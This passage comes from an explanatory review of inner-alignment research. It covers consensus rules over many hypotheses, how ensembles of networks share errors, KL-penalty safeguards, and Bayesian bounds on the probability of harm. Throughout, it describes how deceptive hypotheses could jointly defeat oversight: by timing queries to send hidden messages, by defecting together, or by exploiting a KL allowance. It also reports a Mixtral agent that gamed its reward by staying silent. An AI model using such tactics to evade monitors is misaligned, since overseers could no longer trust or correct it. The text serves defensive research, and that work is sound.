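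Kosoy also assumed that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, and said she would like a formal justification. In another comment, she noted that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis. For example, turning left now and turning right later might belong to two different safe routes, but a car that does both goes off the road.

Christiano agreed that Kosoy had settled how many queries a learner needs when the demonstrator is deterministic. For a random demonstrator, he expected the number to grow with $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$, which is 10,000 in the example above. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over easily, because error probabilities can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity. If the ratio were $2^{100}$, as Christiano feared, neither Kosoy's learner nor a full consensus would be practical.

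### The cost of running many hypotheses

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski accepted the basic argument for the consensus rule, which is that if one of the consulted hypotheses is honest and always accurate, the malign ones can only agree with it or block the output. But he had several objections to relying on the rule.

Consulting 100 neural networks takes about 100 times as much computation as consulting one. Demski suggested that if a training method produces a safe system 10% of the time, about ten networks might be enough, while a rate of 0.01% would require about 10,000. These estimates are on the low side. If the training runs are independent, ten networks at the 10% rate have a 65% chance of including a safe one. A 99% chance requires 44 networks at that rate and about 46,000 at the 0.01% rate.

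Demski also doubted that the runs would be independent. If there is a 10% chance that a method always works and a 90% chance that it never does, the ensemble has a 10% chance of containing a safe network, regardless of its size.

A safe network must also predict as well as its deceptive rivals, or they will displace it, as in Demski's example of Sally. Demski argued that exactly copying a person's behaviour could take at least $10^{100}$ hypotheses, even on the unrealistically low assumption that only 100 neurons are relevant and each has ten possible states.

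Cohen replied that most of the work in learning is finding good hypotheses. A learner that looks for the hypothesis with the most weight has to examine many others anyway, and a consensus rule only requires it to keep the runners-up. Demski agreed that this holds for an idealised learner that compares hypotheses explicitly. But ordinary training adjusts a single network step by step and has no list of runners-up. Saving earlier versions of the network wouldn't help much, because they would resemble the final one and predict less well.

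Cohen didn't claim to have a practical method, but he thought he had reduced the problem to extracting sufficiently different models from a neural network. He thought a few hours of failed attempts weren't enough reason to give up on that. But Demski said that people he knew had already spent much longer on the consensus approach before concluding that it was unproductive.

### Queries as a means of influence

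Demski's most serious objection was that a malign hypothesis can control when the learner asks for help. It might trigger a query when the person is likely to answer badly, or when asking is itself dangerous, for example while a self-driving car is swerving to avoid a crash. Even in safer settings, every query changes the outside world a little.

According to Cohen, asking for help at a bad moment is dangerous whether or not any hypothesis is deceptive. The learner imitates what the person would do if asked to take over. If a person who suddenly took the wheel would crash, accurate hypotheses predict the crash, and the learner crashes the car on its own. Demski answered that a person who is actually driving behaves differently from one who has to put down a drink first. Cohen proposed warning the person a few steps ahead, so that they would already be following the road in a simulator when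 the learner needed an answer. Demski doubted that this procedure would be airtight.

Cohen and Demski also disagreed about how much a hypothesis could communicate through the timing of a query. A deterministic hypothesis can force only one query before it is eliminated. Cohen calculated that choosing which of about half a million steps to query on conveys around 20 bits, and thought that even a billion well-timed queries couldn't cause human extinction. Demski considered it unacceptable to leave a sufficiently intelligent adversary any channel.

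A group of hypotheses could send a longer message. If eighty hypotheses each choose a different step out of a million, the pattern of queries can convey about 1,200 bits, enough for 150 characters of ordinary text. This would require much closer coordination than a joint defection, since each hypothesis would need to know which step to choose, and all eighty would lose their weight. Cohen noted that any hypothesis outside the plan could spoil the message by forcing a query of its own, and that the operators could add random queries to obscure it.

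Christiano raised the possibility of many systems stopping to ask for help at the same time. A joint defection could cause this if they all used the same hypotheses. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that would research how to organise the rest, rather than with trillions of robots that need supervision.

The learner may also have to keep asking forever. Demski pointed out that no computable function of the programs' length limits how long it may take to eliminate every wrong program, since a short program can go an extraordinarily long time before its first error. The operators therefore can't keep the learner in a safe training environment until all disagreements end. Cohen thought the continued questions would be a small burden, because one person could answer for many copies of the learner.

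None of these replies covers a hypothesis that does harm through the physical side effects of running it, for instance by interfering with nearby hardware. Kosoy pointed out that a consensus rule doesn't protect against this, because the harm doesn't depend on the output. Cohen agreed that the point was worth noting.

### Correlated errors in neural networks

A consensus rule fails if every member of the top set makes the same error, even if none is deceptive. A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* thought this could easily happen to the neural networks in an ensemble, because they share a training method and learn similar quirks from the same data. Cohen agreed, and said he claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

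Suppose a learner uses an ensemble of five networks, each wrong 1% of the time, to choose between two outputs. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together once in ten billion decisions. If half of each network's errors come from a cause that misleads all five, they are wrong together once in 200 decisions. The learner never asks for help in these cases because the networks agree.

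Hubinger thought there was strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and increasingly so with size. The matching experiments by Aharon and colleagues partly fit this view, since similar models often agreed without deliberate coordination. But the experiments used questions of taste, which have no right answer, so they don't measure shared errors.

Kosoy suggested making the networks more varied by starting them from different random settings, adding noise to their training, or evolving a population of them. She also proposed training a rival network to give the opposite prediction and checking how much harder it was to train. Hubinger thought it would be very difficult to get anything like the heaviest $N$ hypotheses from a search that normally finds only one. More variety would help only if at least one of the resulting networks was both honest and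 accurate. Realizability guarantees this for the idealised learner, but nothing guarantees it for an ensemble.

### Using the top set to restrain another agent

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies the top set to agents that learn to maximise a reward. A common safeguard penalises such an agent for behaving differently from a model that imitates trusted people. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how strongly the agent's actions indicate that they came from the agent rather than the imitator.

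Their first result shows how light hypotheses can undermine this safeguard together. Adding a few instructions to any hypothesis about the trusted people produces a version that makes the same predictions until a certain new event and then starts maximising reward. If the instructions take $k$ bits, the altered version has at least $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the original, and no data from before the event can change that ratio. Because the same alteration works for every hypothesis, the altered versions together hold at least about $2^{-k}$ of the total weight, though each may be extremely light. They all switch at the same event because the proof constructs them that way.

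With $k = 20$, their combined share is about a millionth. A learner that only sampled its actions from the imitator would rarely be affected. But an agent that searches for reward can deliberately adopt the switched behaviour, and its KL divergence from the imitator is only about 20 bits, however long it continues. More training data doesn't solve the problem, because simple new events keep occurring.

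An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, produced a mild form of this behaviour. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because this led the student to stay silent too, and the scoring model gave empty replies a middling reward. Switching to silence used much of the KL allowance at the start, but staying silent used little afterwards. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above that of the agent with the larger KL allowance 89% of the time. The result shows that an agent can amplify simple behaviour to which its imitator assigns low probability, though Cohen and his co-authors didn't find deceptive hypotheses inside Mixtral.

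Their remedy is to replace the imitator with one that gives each action the minimum probability in the top set. Let $\nu_\alpha$ be this cautious imitator, $\mu$ the trusted people's actual policy, and $\pi$ the agent's. If $\mu$ is in the top set, then $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than $\mu$ does, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

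An agent that stays close to the cautious imitator therefore stays at least as close to the trusted people. Deceptive hypotheses can't loosen this limit together, because adding hypotheses to the top set can only lower the minimum, but they can tighten it until the agent has no permitted action and has to ask for help.

Nobody has yet built a practical learner of this kind. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* suggests that an ensemble might be a step towards one, but its authors are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover every relevant kind of hypothesis.

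### Predicting harm instead of imitating people

A learner can also use its hypotheses to estimate whether a proposed action is harmful. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm that holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the chance that the limit fails:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\ \le\ \sup_i\frac{w_t(i)\,P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,w(i^*)}$$

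Here $i^*$ is the true theory of the world, $w(i^*)$ is its prior weight, and $w_t(i)$ is the current weight of theory $i$. The formula takes the largest value for any single theory instead of summing the values across theories.

Treating theories one at a time is safe because deceptive theories can't hide a danger by denying it together. Suppose the honest theory in the running example predicts certain harm and the eighty deceptive ones predict none. A weighted average would put the risk at 20%, but with $\delta$ at 10%, the honest theory alone raises the limit above 100%, so the action counts as potentially fatal.

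Working together doesn't help deceptive theories raise false alarms either. If one of them predicts certain harm from a safe action, the limit rises to $0.01/(0.1\times0.2)$, or 50%, and it stays there even if all eighty make the same prediction. But a single false alarm may block a useful action, and nobody will find out that the alarm was false unless someone takes the action.

The same work includes a version with a top set. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta\,w(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at all times. The highest harm estimate from any theory in the set is then at least the true risk. A group can defeat this protection only by pushing the true theory out of the set, as in Holtman's case, and the condition on $\alpha$ makes that unlikely.

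In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead describe a design from the AI safety organisation LawZero for a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true. They call it honest if its answers approximate a Bayesian posterior, and disinterested if it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. To make it disinterested, they train it without selecting for the consequences of its predictions. Any part of a larger system that needs to pursue goals would be separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor would check its actions.

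This training is meant to prevent the predictor from developing goals of its own. It wouldn't necessarily remove a deceptive hypothesis from the posterior that the predictor approximates, since such a hypothesis keeps its weight by being accurate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that an honest predictor can be wrong if its prior is bad or its data are insufficient. Honesty in this sense doesn't limit the weight of deceptive hypotheses, individually or combined. If they held 80% of the posterior and all supported the same false statement, a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would give that statement a probability of at least 80%.
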